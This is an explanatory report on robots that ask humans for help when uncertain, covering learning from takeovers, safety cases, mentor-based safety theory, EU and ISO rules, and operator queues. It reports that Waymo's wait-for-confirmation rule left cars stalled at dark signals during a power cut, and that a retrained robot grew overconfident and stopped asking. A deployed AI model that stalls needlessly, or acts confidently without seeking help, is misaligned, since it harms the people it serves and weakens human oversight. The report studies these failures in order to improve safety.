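When a person takes over also indicates how much risk they will accept. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the networks in HG-DAgger's ensemble disagreed each time the driver took over, and used the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold had about twelve times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. A robot could later use such a threshold to decide when to ask for help, although they left this for future work.

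People also correct some parts of a movement more consistently than others. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied human takeovers on a task that involved plugging in a phone charger. The spread of the corrections was about three times as large for the arm's least consistent joint as for its most consistent one. Their method trains a network to predict both the human correction and its consistency. The method keeps the robot close to the correction where people are consistent, and gives reinforcement learning more freedom elsewhere to find something better.

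The largest gain came in hanging snack packets on a rack. The original policy never succeeded, an earlier method that also learned from takeovers succeeded 21.7% of the time, and BEE succeeded 85.0% of the time. People controlled the robot for 17.0% of the training steps with BEE and 62.1% with the earlier method. A version of BEE that copied the raw corrections did much worse. But the reduction in human control varied by task. When the robot was learning to align a cloth with a frame, people still controlled it for 65.3% of the steps.

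### Do requests decline, and do old skills survive?

A robot that learns from help should need less help over time. Zhao and colleagues report only averages over all of training, so their figures can't show a decline. Kelly and colleagues needed fewer labels in HG-DAgger's last training round because the car was already avoiding unsafe states. Hoque and colleagues counted takeovers per successful run during and after training, both on the ring task and on a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs.

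| Task and method | Takeovers in training | Takeovers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cable, HG-DAgger | 1.55 | 0.40 |
| Cable, ThriftyDAgger | 1.42 | 0.40 |
| Ring, HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Ring, ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 1.35 |

Requests fell in three cases and rose in the fourth, where the person's actions per run still fell by about half, from 43.6 to 21.3, because the takeovers became shorter. The number of requests is also a poor measure of learning for ThriftyDAgger, which sets its thresholds to use up a budget. If it keeps recalculating them, a better policy will still ask in the riskiest 1% of the states it visits.

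Fewer requests can also mean that the robot has become overconfident. In Yuan and colleagues' ambiguous cup trials, retraining on takeovers cut requests for needed help from five in 20 to none and raised successes from 13 to 16. But the robot also acted and failed four times, up from two. A developer who tracked only requests would have missed this increase, although with so few trials it could be chance.

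New training can also damage old skills, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. DAgger limits it by retraining on all the data collected so far, which is practical for a small network but takes a lot of computation for a VLA model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, policies that learned from HG-DAgger or EnsembleDAgger takeovers did not reliably keep their original abilities. On the block task, they failed or lost one of the two ways of placing the block.

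Yuan and colleagues avoid this by leaving the original policy unchanged. A small second network learns to adjust the policy's actions, and the robot applies the adjustments to only five of its ten proposals, so the old behaviour remains among the options. Bahety and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also leave the VLA model unchanged, but a correction applied in the wrong situation can still spoil a task that the robot used to do well.

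*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLA model without further training. The robot arm moves towards objects by itself and asks for help when a camera-based detector and the model's plan both indicate that the gripper is about to open or close. The person then guides the arm with a joystick, while the software blends their commands with the model's proposed movements. Seventeen people without disabilities used the system to rearrange objects on a table. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks on average, compared with 13.7% when the model worked from spoken commands alone and 96.3% with only a joystick.

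Participants found Assistron less mentally and physically demanding than the joystick, but trusted it less. They spoke or used the joystick 56.5% of the time. Because the model does not learn from this help, the arm will ask again the next time it is about to grasp the same cup.

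## What must be true for deferring to a human to make a robot safer?

A help request makes a robot safer only if the robot detects the danger in time, waits without causing harm, and gets an answer that leads to a better action than the one it would have taken. Engineers can set out these conditions in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for a robot that clears cups and pans from a kitchen used by adults would not cover the same robot in a nursery.

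### Five claims and their evidence

Suppose the kitchen robot defers to a person whenever its learned action is unfamiliar. Its safety case needs evidence for five claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects unfamiliar states in time | Warning times in runs with new objects, rooms and lighting | A kind of change that the tests left out, or alarms that come only after the damage |
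| It can reach a safe stop | Trial stops at every stage of the task, including with full loads and during power cuts | A stage at which every available stop causes harm |
| It gets a competent answer soon enough | Timed answers from ordinary users who have only the information the robot gives them | Nobody is there, or the person cannot see what is wrong |
| It hands over control cleanly | Recordings of handovers in both directions, including interrupted ones | The arm jerks, or person and robot each think the other is in control |
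| It makes few enough confident errors | A large number of representative runs without a harmful error | A change in the robot's software or its surroundings |

A failure at any stage can undo the benefit of the others. Suppose the robot would cause harm 200 times a year if it always acted alone. With deferral, it reacts in time in 80% of those cases, reaches a safe stop in 95% of those, gets a right answer from the operator in 95% of those, and completes 98% of the handovers cleanly. Deferral prevents 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 71%, of the incidents, and 58 remain. In 40 of these, the robot reacted too late or not at all, so better operators would help little. Raising the share of right answers from 95% to 99% would prevent only six more incidents.

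The robot will also stop when its own action would have been fine. If it does so 2,000 times a year and each stop has a 1% chance of causing harm, for example because somebody trips over the robot, deferring adds 20 incidents a year. At about 7%, the added harm would cancel out the whole benefit of deferring.

Evidence that a robot detects failures in time has to include the spread of warning times. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second, needs 0.2 seconds to process an image and brakes at 2 metres per second squared takes 0.7 seconds to stop. LM-X's average warning of 1.54 seconds is longer than that, but the average would be the same if half the warnings came 3 seconds before the failure and half came 0.08 seconds before it. The robot would then stop too late in half the cases.

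Confident errors are hard to test for mainly because the tests need so many runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains a harmful error, a tester needs about 3,000 representative runs without one. To show the same for one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. The runs must also resemble actual use, since INSIGHT's best classifier missed far more of the steps that needed help once the kitchen had changed. Retraining the robot on the help it receives produces a new policy, for which the old runs are weaker evidence. A developer can therefore collect corrections continuously but release a retrained policy only after repeating the tests.

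Handing control to a person creates its own hazards, such as two people steering the same arm. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), prevents this by requiring that when a machine has several control positions, using one blocks all the others except their stop controls. The regulation does not clearly settle whether software may blend a person's commands with the robot's own, as Assistron does, because a learned policy is not a control position.

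The regulation also lets an automatic machine restart by itself after a stop only if this creates no hazard. Under Confidence-Based Autonomy, a robot that has asked for help resumes without an answer if the scene changes to one it recognises. In a kitchen, that change might be somebody reaching under the gripper to help, so the robot would need to check separately for people before moving again.

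### When stopping is dangerous

A *safe stop* is a state in which the robot can wait for help without causing harm, and halting does not always produce one. The European Union's Machinery Regulation distinguishes a normal stop, after which the machine cuts power to the motors concerned, from an operational stop, in which the power stays on and the machine checks that it remains stationary. The regulation also requires that the machine not drop anything it is holding. A gripper that needs power to stay closed would fail this requirement in a normal stop, but one held shut by a spring could meet it.

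Suppose an arm has lifted a pan of hot oil from the hob and is carrying it to a heatproof board. Halfway there, the camera shows an unfamiliar object on the board, which is in fact a folded towel. The robot estimates a 20% chance of a spill or a fire if it carries on. It has three other options:

- It can cut the power. If the joints sag even slightly, the oil spills.
- It can hold the pan still and ask. If the chance of a slip or of somebody bumping into the arm is 0.5% per second, and the answer takes a minute, the chance of an accident while waiting is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or 26%.
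- It can return the pan to the hob, which takes three seconds at a risk of 1% per second, and then ask. The chance of an accident is about 3%.

Holding still is worse than carrying on, even if the person then gives a perfect answer. The earlier cost rule, under which a robot asks when p > q + c/C, leaves out this risk. If w is the chance of harm while the robot stops and waits, the rule becomes approximately

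p > w + q + c/C.

If the risk of failure is 20% and w is 26%, the robot should not ask in mid-air. If w is 3%, it should return the pan and ask, provided that the other two terms are small.

To stop safely here, the robot must be able to return the pot to the hob, so the safety case has to cover the journey back. The burner should be off and the space on the hob still free. The return movement should not depend on the policy that has just become unreliable. A conventional controller could follow the recorded path in reverse, but it would still need to check for people and new obstacles. If somebody has put another pot on the hob, the arm needs a second fallback, such as a bare patch of worktop, even though the pot may scorch it.

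Better still, the robot can look at the board before it lifts the pan, while waiting is still harmless. Similarly, a delivery robot can wait at the kerb for as long as necessary before crossing a road, but once it is in the road, its fallback has to be moving to one of the two kerbs.

### Theory for mistakes that cannot be undone

Plaut and colleagues give the clearest mathematical argument for asking in unfamiliar states. In their 2024 model, a robot observes a state x at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, whose action it then takes. Let μₜ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe at step t, if none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

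μ₁(x₁, a₁) × μ₂(x₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, a_T).

A low average risk per step is not enough under this measure. A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

The main assumption is *local generalisation*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in state x, then for any other state x′

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

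where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the states. In words, an action that the mentor chose in a similar state is almost as safe here as the action the mentor would choose here.

The algorithm predicts the mentor's action, then finds the nearest state in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If this state is too far away, the robot asks. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions. The distance test is stricter than the one in Confidence-Based Autonomy, which accepts any nearby demonstration. In the earlier table-clearing example, the teacher used the left arm for cups at 10 and 15 centimetres, and the nearest cup for the right arm was at 29. If the robot selects the right arm for a cup at 12 centimetres, it passes the old test because there is a demonstration two centimetres away, but under the new test with a limit of five centimetres it has to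 ask, because the nearest right-arm demonstration is 17 centimetres away.

This limits the harm from each mistake. If L is 0.001 per centimetre and the robot acts alone only within five centimetres of a matching example, a wrong choice of arm adds at most half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Ten such mistakes add at most about five points. The other half of the proof limits the number of mistakes, which requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If n numbers describe the state, the expected result is

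extra risk of catastrophe ≤ K × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

where K collects the constants. The extra risk is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the robot's. It approaches zero for robots designed for longer and longer lifetimes, and so does the share of steps at which they ask.

The guarantee fails if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. To show why, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible states into many small sections and choose the safe action independently in each, so the robot can't use an answer from one section to work out the safe action in another. If there are 1,000 sections, L is 1 and all states lie between 0 and 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 4,000. But a robot that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and after 50,000 wrong guesses its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about four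 in a million.

Like the bound in their 2025 work, this one shrinks too slowly to help a real robot. If the state has four numbers and K is 1, the bound falls below 100% only after about 25 trillion steps, or 80,000 years at ten steps per second. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The detectors that scored close to chance on one group of LIBERO tasks are far from perfect. The proof also assumes that the robot observes the full state, which is false when a cup contains coffee but looks empty.

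A second line of theory uses disagreement between models instead of distance. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider an imitator that never gets a fresh start, like a driver with only one car. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, gives each a weight for plausibility, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At every step it makes a shortlist of leading models. A model is on the shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it. It asks with the probability that is left over:

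θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | h),

where the minimum covers the shortlisted models π, and h is everything that has happened so far.

Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator will use the left arm 90% of the time and the right arm 10%, while another predicts 70% and 30%. The minimums are 70% and 10%, which add up to 80%, so the imitator asks the other 20% of the time. If the second model predicted 10% and 90%, the imitator would ask 80% of the time. If both models predicted 50% and 50%, it would never ask. Under this rule, QRIO would not have kept asking about the post once the models agreed that people pass on either side.

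Let w be the weight that the true model of the demonstrator has at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that

P(the true model is always on the shortlist) ≥ 1 − α/w.

While the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action itself, so it cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take. Overall, the chance that it ever takes such an action is at most 1% when w is 1% and α is 0.01%. The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator would cause only rarely.

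They also limit how often the imitator asks. If A is the number of possible actions and θₜ is the chance of asking at step t, the expected value of Σ θₜ³ is at most

A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because the total is finite, requests become rarer over time, though they may never stop. With the values above and two actions, the limit is nearly five quadrillion, which is too large to give any practical assurance. The method did far better than this limit in a toy simulation, where the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agent's demanding clients. The imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

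The proof requires the true demonstrator to be on the initial list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. The designer must also set α well below w without knowing w. A VLA model has no list of candidate demonstrators. The closest practical equivalent is an ensemble, but its networks can all share the same mistake, in which case the true demonstrator is missing from the shortlist and the guarantee does not apply.

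Newer work lets the robot aim for more than imitation. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes software that learns from rewards between 0 and 1 but also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After a long period of high rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. A mentor takes over when the expected value of its best plan is −1 or lower. Suppose L is 99 and familiar work earns 0.9. If even the best plan has a 2% chance of the large loss, its value is 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 99, or about −1.1, so the mentor takes over. If the chance is 1%, the value is about −0.1 and the software acts alone.

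The mentor has to know a safe action but does not have to recognise every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their learner, when acting alone, never causes an event of a sufficiently simple kind unless a mentor has already caused one. It also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor or better. But the learner is idealised. It weighs up every computable model of the world, which no computer can do.

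These proofs support asking for help in unfamiliar states, but they all assume that the robot can stop safely, that the mentor acts within the same time step, while the pan is exactly where it was, and that the handover never fails. Plaut and colleagues measure the robot's safety relative to the mentor's, so their guarantee is worthless if the mentor is careless. They suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes use altogether if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

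### What the rules required in late 2026

ISO, the international standards organisation, has separate safety standards for industrial robots and for robots that serve the public. The industrial standard is ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from February 2025. Its first part, *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and household products. It would normally cover an arm in a warehouse closed to the public, but not the kitchen robot. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that designers can still apply the standard's principles to other robots.

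According to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, the 2025 edition of the standard is the first major revision since 2011 and makes functional safety requirements more explicit. Functional safety concerns the reliability of the circuits and software that stop a machine or keep it within limits. A manufacturer who uses a learned detector to trigger a protective stop would have to show that the detector is reliable enough for that job, which is much harder to show for a detector than for a gate switch.

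The standard for service robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft covers physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety. An earlier version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for service robots in road traffic, so it would not cover what a delivery robot should do when it becomes uncertain halfway across a road. ISO is also working on requirements common to industrial and service robots, but that document, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, had reached only the working-draft stage in April 2026.

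Stopping safely is harder for humanoid robots, because a robot that balances on two legs falls over if it loses power. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

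The Machinery Regulation is law, unlike the ISO standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The European Union included several requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
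- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- It must record data on the safety decisions its software makes, and the manufacturer must keep them for a year.
- Where relevant, it must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way that operators understand.

For all machines, the regulation forbids changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard, so a robot that depends on a remote operator needs a safe stop that works without the connection. Designers should also avoid monitoring tasks that require long concentration, which is a problem for methods such as HG-DAgger that rely on a person watching constantly.

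The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that retrains itself after each answer seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a VLA model qualifies if the developer froze it before sale. The regulation might not cover a home robot at all, because it excludes household appliances that come under the EU's separate rules for low-voltage or radio equipment.

The classification affects who checks the robot. The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that need an assessment by an outside body. Two of them cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, one for separate safety components and the other for machines with such systems built in. A learned detector that triggers protective stops could fall into either category if it counts as self-evolving. Using the robot's uncertainty estimate as part of its official protection may therefore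 bring stricter scrutiny than using it only to decide when to ask for advice.

The rules for AI in machinery changed again in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from most of the direct requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to an article in Social Europe, the change could weaken protection for workers as AI takes over functions that mechanical safeguards once performed. The new law requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether protection weakens depends largely on the requirements the Commission adopts.

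### Limits that do not depend on confidence

There is a strong argument that the safety case should rest on something other than the robot's estimate of its own reliability. A limit on speed, force or workspace works even when the robot is confidently wrong. For example, a separate controller can stop the arm at the edge of the table regardless of why the policy commanded it to go farther. Engineers can also test such a limit directly, without anticipating every unfamiliar object.

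The physics supports this view. An arm's moving parts with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carry 5 joules of energy at 1 metre per second and 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. With the reaction time and braking given above, the stopping distance falls from 45 centimetres to less than 7. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design where they can, for example by making the arm light and slow, and to add protective measures such as alarms only for the risks that remain.

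Limits on movement cannot prevent every kind of harm. A robot arm can stay within its speed, force and workspace limits and still tip hot oil over somebody or hand them the wrong tablets. To prevent such errors, either the robot or somebody else has to notice that the robot may have misunderstood the situation.

Suppose 1,000 errors would each injure someone, 600 through a collision and 400 through a spill or a wrong object. Limits that prevent 90% of the collision injuries, but none of the others, leave 460 injuries. A confidence check that prevents 70% of both kinds leaves 300. If the two work independently, using both leaves 138 injuries, 18 of them from collisions. If the confidence check fails completely in an unfamiliar kitchen, the limits still keep collision injuries to 60.

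The learned policy must not be able to loosen the limits that the independent controller sets on speed, force and workspace. The robot can slow down as its confidence falls, which also gives a person more time to respond, but it should never exceed those limits, however confident it is.

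## What happens when the human is slow, overloaded or wrong?

The time a robot gains by slowing down is of little use if its operator is busy with another robot. Companies that run fleets want each operator to look after many robots, because a robot that needs its own operator saves no labour.

### One operator and twenty robots

Suppose one operator supports twenty delivery robots and each request takes two minutes. The operator can serve 30 requests an hour, or 1.5 per robot. If all twenty robots ask at once, the last one waits 38 minutes and the average wait is 19 minutes.

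Queues also form when the operator has time to spare, because requests come at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the average wait is

W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ)),

where S is the time each request takes and ρ is the share of the operator's time that requests fill.

| Requests per hour | Operator's time in use | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 |
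| 24 | 80% | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 9 |
| 28.5 | 95% | 19 |

Going from 24 requests an hour to 27 adds an eighth to the operator's work but more than doubles the robots' wait. A manager who sees the operator idle for a tenth of the shift may add another robot, although the robots already wait nine minutes for an answer.

The formula assumes that the robots ask independently. If they did, at 24 requests an hour, five or more would arrive within the same two minutes only about once a day. Real requests cluster, because a snowfall or a power cut can make many robots uncertain at the same time. Robots in a fleet also tend to run copies of the same policy, so a situation unfamiliar to one is unfamiliar to all.

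Sharing operators between cities helps when the trouble is local, because operators elsewhere can take some of the requests. But if two operators share forty robots that all ask at once, sharing doesn't help, and the last robot still waits 38 minutes.

### What 99.2% measures in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, has used robots to deliver groceries in Seoul's Gangnam District since February 2025. The robots drove 99.2% of their total distance without human intervention, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). The headline of *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) suggests that the figure is a share of trips. Both articles take the figure from the company, and neither cites a study.

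The two measures can differ widely. On a two-kilometre trip, 0.8% of the distance is 16 metres, about the width of a large road. A robot that needed a person for one such crossing on every trip would score 99.2% and never complete a delivery alone. Time spent standing still waiting for an answer doesn't lower the score either, because the robot covers no distance.

The staffing figures are more informative about workload. At launch, one operator had to watch two or three robots constantly on a screen. By April 2026 an operator could look after ten or more, and by December more than twenty, which is roughly the whole fleet. Lee reports that operators now receive a task only when a robot needs help. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level.

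That fall does not mean the operator has less to do, because the number of robots per operator rose about eightfold over the same period, which cancels it out. Each robot also travels much farther in a month than at launch. The service has clearly become more efficient, but a sudden change in the streets that once affected two or three of an operator's robots could now affect twenty. The company's figures are averages and do not show how long the robots wait on a bad day.

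### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut on 20 December 2025 overloaded the remote agents who help Waymo's driverless taxis. It hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion.

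Waymo (2026) later gave California's transport regulator a timeline. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. The cars wait for an answer in this situation, so some sat at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, mistakenly describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The backlog did not cause all of the stops, because the count includes stops for heavy traffic and for other drivers' erratic behaviour. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the others, somebody had to fetch the car, which is consistent with the 63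 retrievals that SFCTA reports.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The emergency services also had to wait to reach a human. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

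Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that remote agents may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Suppose three cars are stopped in a line and the one at the back requested help first. An agent who handles requests in order will tell that car to go, but it can't move because the cars ahead are still blocking it.

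Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, because each car did roughly what Waymo intended, but too few people were available to answer. However, Waymo had also chosen to have its cars wait for confirmation, a rule it says it set out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Such a rule can be unsafe when applied to 829 cars, even if it is safe for one.

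On ordinary days the system needs few people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explains that agents do not monitor the cars. A shared pool of agents answers the cars' questions, on average within seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves its question before anyone answers. Asking early causes little delay if the car can keep driving while it waits. At a dark signal the car stood still, so any delay in the queue kept it stopped on the road for longer. Fewer agents may also be available for a given request than the total suggests, since each can answer only the kinds of request they are certified to handle.

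Outsiders can't easily check how much the industry depends on remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often people assist their vehicles. Several did disclose one-way transmission delays, which averaged between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds. These delays matter most when a person drives the vehicle remotely, as Tesla allows at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. A stationary car waiting for a yes or no is held up far more by a queue of several minutes than by the transmission delay. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance.

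### A remote operator in the living room

Makers of home robots have a different arrangement. 1X, for example, lets owners of its NEO humanoid book a person to help the robot. Fortune (2025) reported in October that a remote operator had performed every task in a Wall Street Journal test of NEO. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes 1X's later description, in which NEO "works autonomously by default" and owners can schedule a company expert to guide it through any chore it doesn't know. But OODA Loop notes that 1X has not specified which functions will work fully autonomously, so buyers cannot tell how often NEO will need a person.

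Appointments prevent a pile-up like the one in San Francisco, because the company can limit how many it offers in an hour. They don't help with unforeseen problems. If NEO meets an unfamiliar object on Monday afternoon and the expert comes on Tuesday, it needs a way to leave the task safely until then. Some of the worst cases may not arise. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Journal that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things.

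Getting this help reduces the household's privacy. The Jerusalem Post reports that people who ordered NEO in advance would have to agree to let operators look into their homes so that 1X could collect training data. Owners can decide when an operator takes control, block off parts of the home and have the software blur people in the picture. Børnich presents this as a trade-off in which the robot works better the more data its owner shares. The settings can also make the help itself worse, because an operator who sees a person only as a blur has less information when moving the robot's arm past them.

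Companies also differ in how they count human help. Figure, another maker of humanoids, reports that its robots succeeded in 56% of attempts across 30 homes they had never been in. Figure's scoring rule, as quoted by Token Runner, counts an attempt as a failure if a person has to intervene for safety. Woowa Brothers' measure would still count an attempt as almost entirely autonomous if a person stepped in for the last metre.

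### Watching, taking over and approving

Even an operator supervising a single robot may respond late or badly. Experiments on other kinds of monitoring, most of them with drivers or students, give some idea of how this happens.

People's attention fades quickly. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Supervising a robot becomes more like this task as the robot improves and its errors become rarer. Woowa Brothers and Waymo avoid the problem by calling operators only when a robot asks for help, but then nobody is watching when a robot is wrong but confident enough not to ask.

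An operator who is called in needs time to work out what is going on. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at motorway speed, with no emergency. The median takeover took about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds if the driver had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed even longer, around 35 to 40 seconds, to steer steadily again. LM-X's average warning of 1.54 seconds before a failure is far too short for a person by either measure, so the robot has to stop by itself and get the person's help afterwards.

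False alarms make people respond less. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted students at a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. In INSIGHT's familiar kitchen, only about a third of the requests from the entropy threshold were necessary. An operator who behaved like those students, and couldn't tell which requests were necessary, would answer about a third of them and so ignore about two-thirds of the necessary ones, which would remove most of the benefit of the threshold's high recall.

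People also approve what a machine proposes without checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, against 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. People could make the same error when a robot asks, "Shall I put this cup in the bin?" If 99 of its 100 proposals are right, an operator who approves everything will seem 99% accurate but catch no mistakes.

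A person can also overrule a robot that is right to hesitate. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport safety board, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up pupils. The car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but nobody crashed.

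This request made the car less safe, because it would have been right to stay where it was. Waymo's letter to the senator points out that a car can reject an agent's advice. The senator's office replies, with good reason, that the Austin incident casts doubt on that safeguard. A car that asks because it can't tell whether the signals are active has little basis for rejecting the answer. It can still reject advice to drive into a cyclist it detects, because it is already confident that the advice is wrong. Designers could reduce the danger by adding checks only for answers that let the car move off, for example by asking a second agent. However, two agents who see the same poor image may make the same mistake.

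### Teaching two robots at once

If a robot pauses when it is unsure, its teacher can attend to another robot until it needs help. Chernova and Veloso (2008), in *Teaching Multi-Robot Coordination using Demonstration of Communication and State Sharing*, used Confident Execution to let one teacher train two QRIO humanoids. Each robot stood at a ramp that delivered coloured balls, which it could sort into a left or right bin or pass to its partner. When it was not confident in any choice, it said "What should I do now?", opened its arms and lit up its head. The teacher then chose an action on a screen while the other robot carried on.

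To share the work fairly, each robot had to know whether its partner had run out of balls. In one version, the software sent that information automatically. Each robot then had eight possible states, since it detected a red, yellow or blue ball or none, and its partner's queue was either empty or not. With one demonstration per state, the two robots needed 16 in all. In the other version, the teacher also demonstrated when to send the information. Each robot then had to keep track of which of two messages it had last sent, which doubled the number of states and brought the total to 32 demonstrations.

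The experiment shows that one person can teach two robots this way, but it is weak evidence about larger groups. Even in the ThriftyDAgger test, each person had only three robots. Chernova and Veloso did not measure the teacher's workload or compare the method with one in which the robots never pause. Waiting was also harmless in their task, because a ball could sit at the top of the ramp until the teacher was free. Even with two robots, requests clustered, because both started with no knowledge and asked for help with their first ball. Twenty robots learning separately would likewise make twenty requests at the start.

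### Shortening the queue and making it safer to wait

An operator with several requests can start with the robot for which waiting is most dangerous. Suppose nineteen robots are parked on the pavement and a twentieth has stopped on a road, where its chance of an accident is 5% per minute. If the operator answers it last, after 40 minutes, the chance of an accident by then is 87%. If the operator answers it first, after two minutes, the chance is about 10%, and the other robots each wait two minutes longer. This requires each robot to report how dangerous its position is, which is different from how unsure it is. According to SFCTA, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors at a public hearing in March 2026 that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, but no results from it have been published.

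A company can also limit the number of robots per operator. If each robot works alone for 48 minutes between two-minute requests, an operator could support 25 of them, but only if their requests never overlapped. A worst-case limit depends on how long a robot can safely wait. If that is ten minutes and all the robots might ask at once, the limit is six, because the sixth robot waits ten minutes while the operator serves the other five. Seoul's ratio of more than twenty is defensible only if the robots can wait far longer than ten minutes or are very unlikely to need help at the same time.

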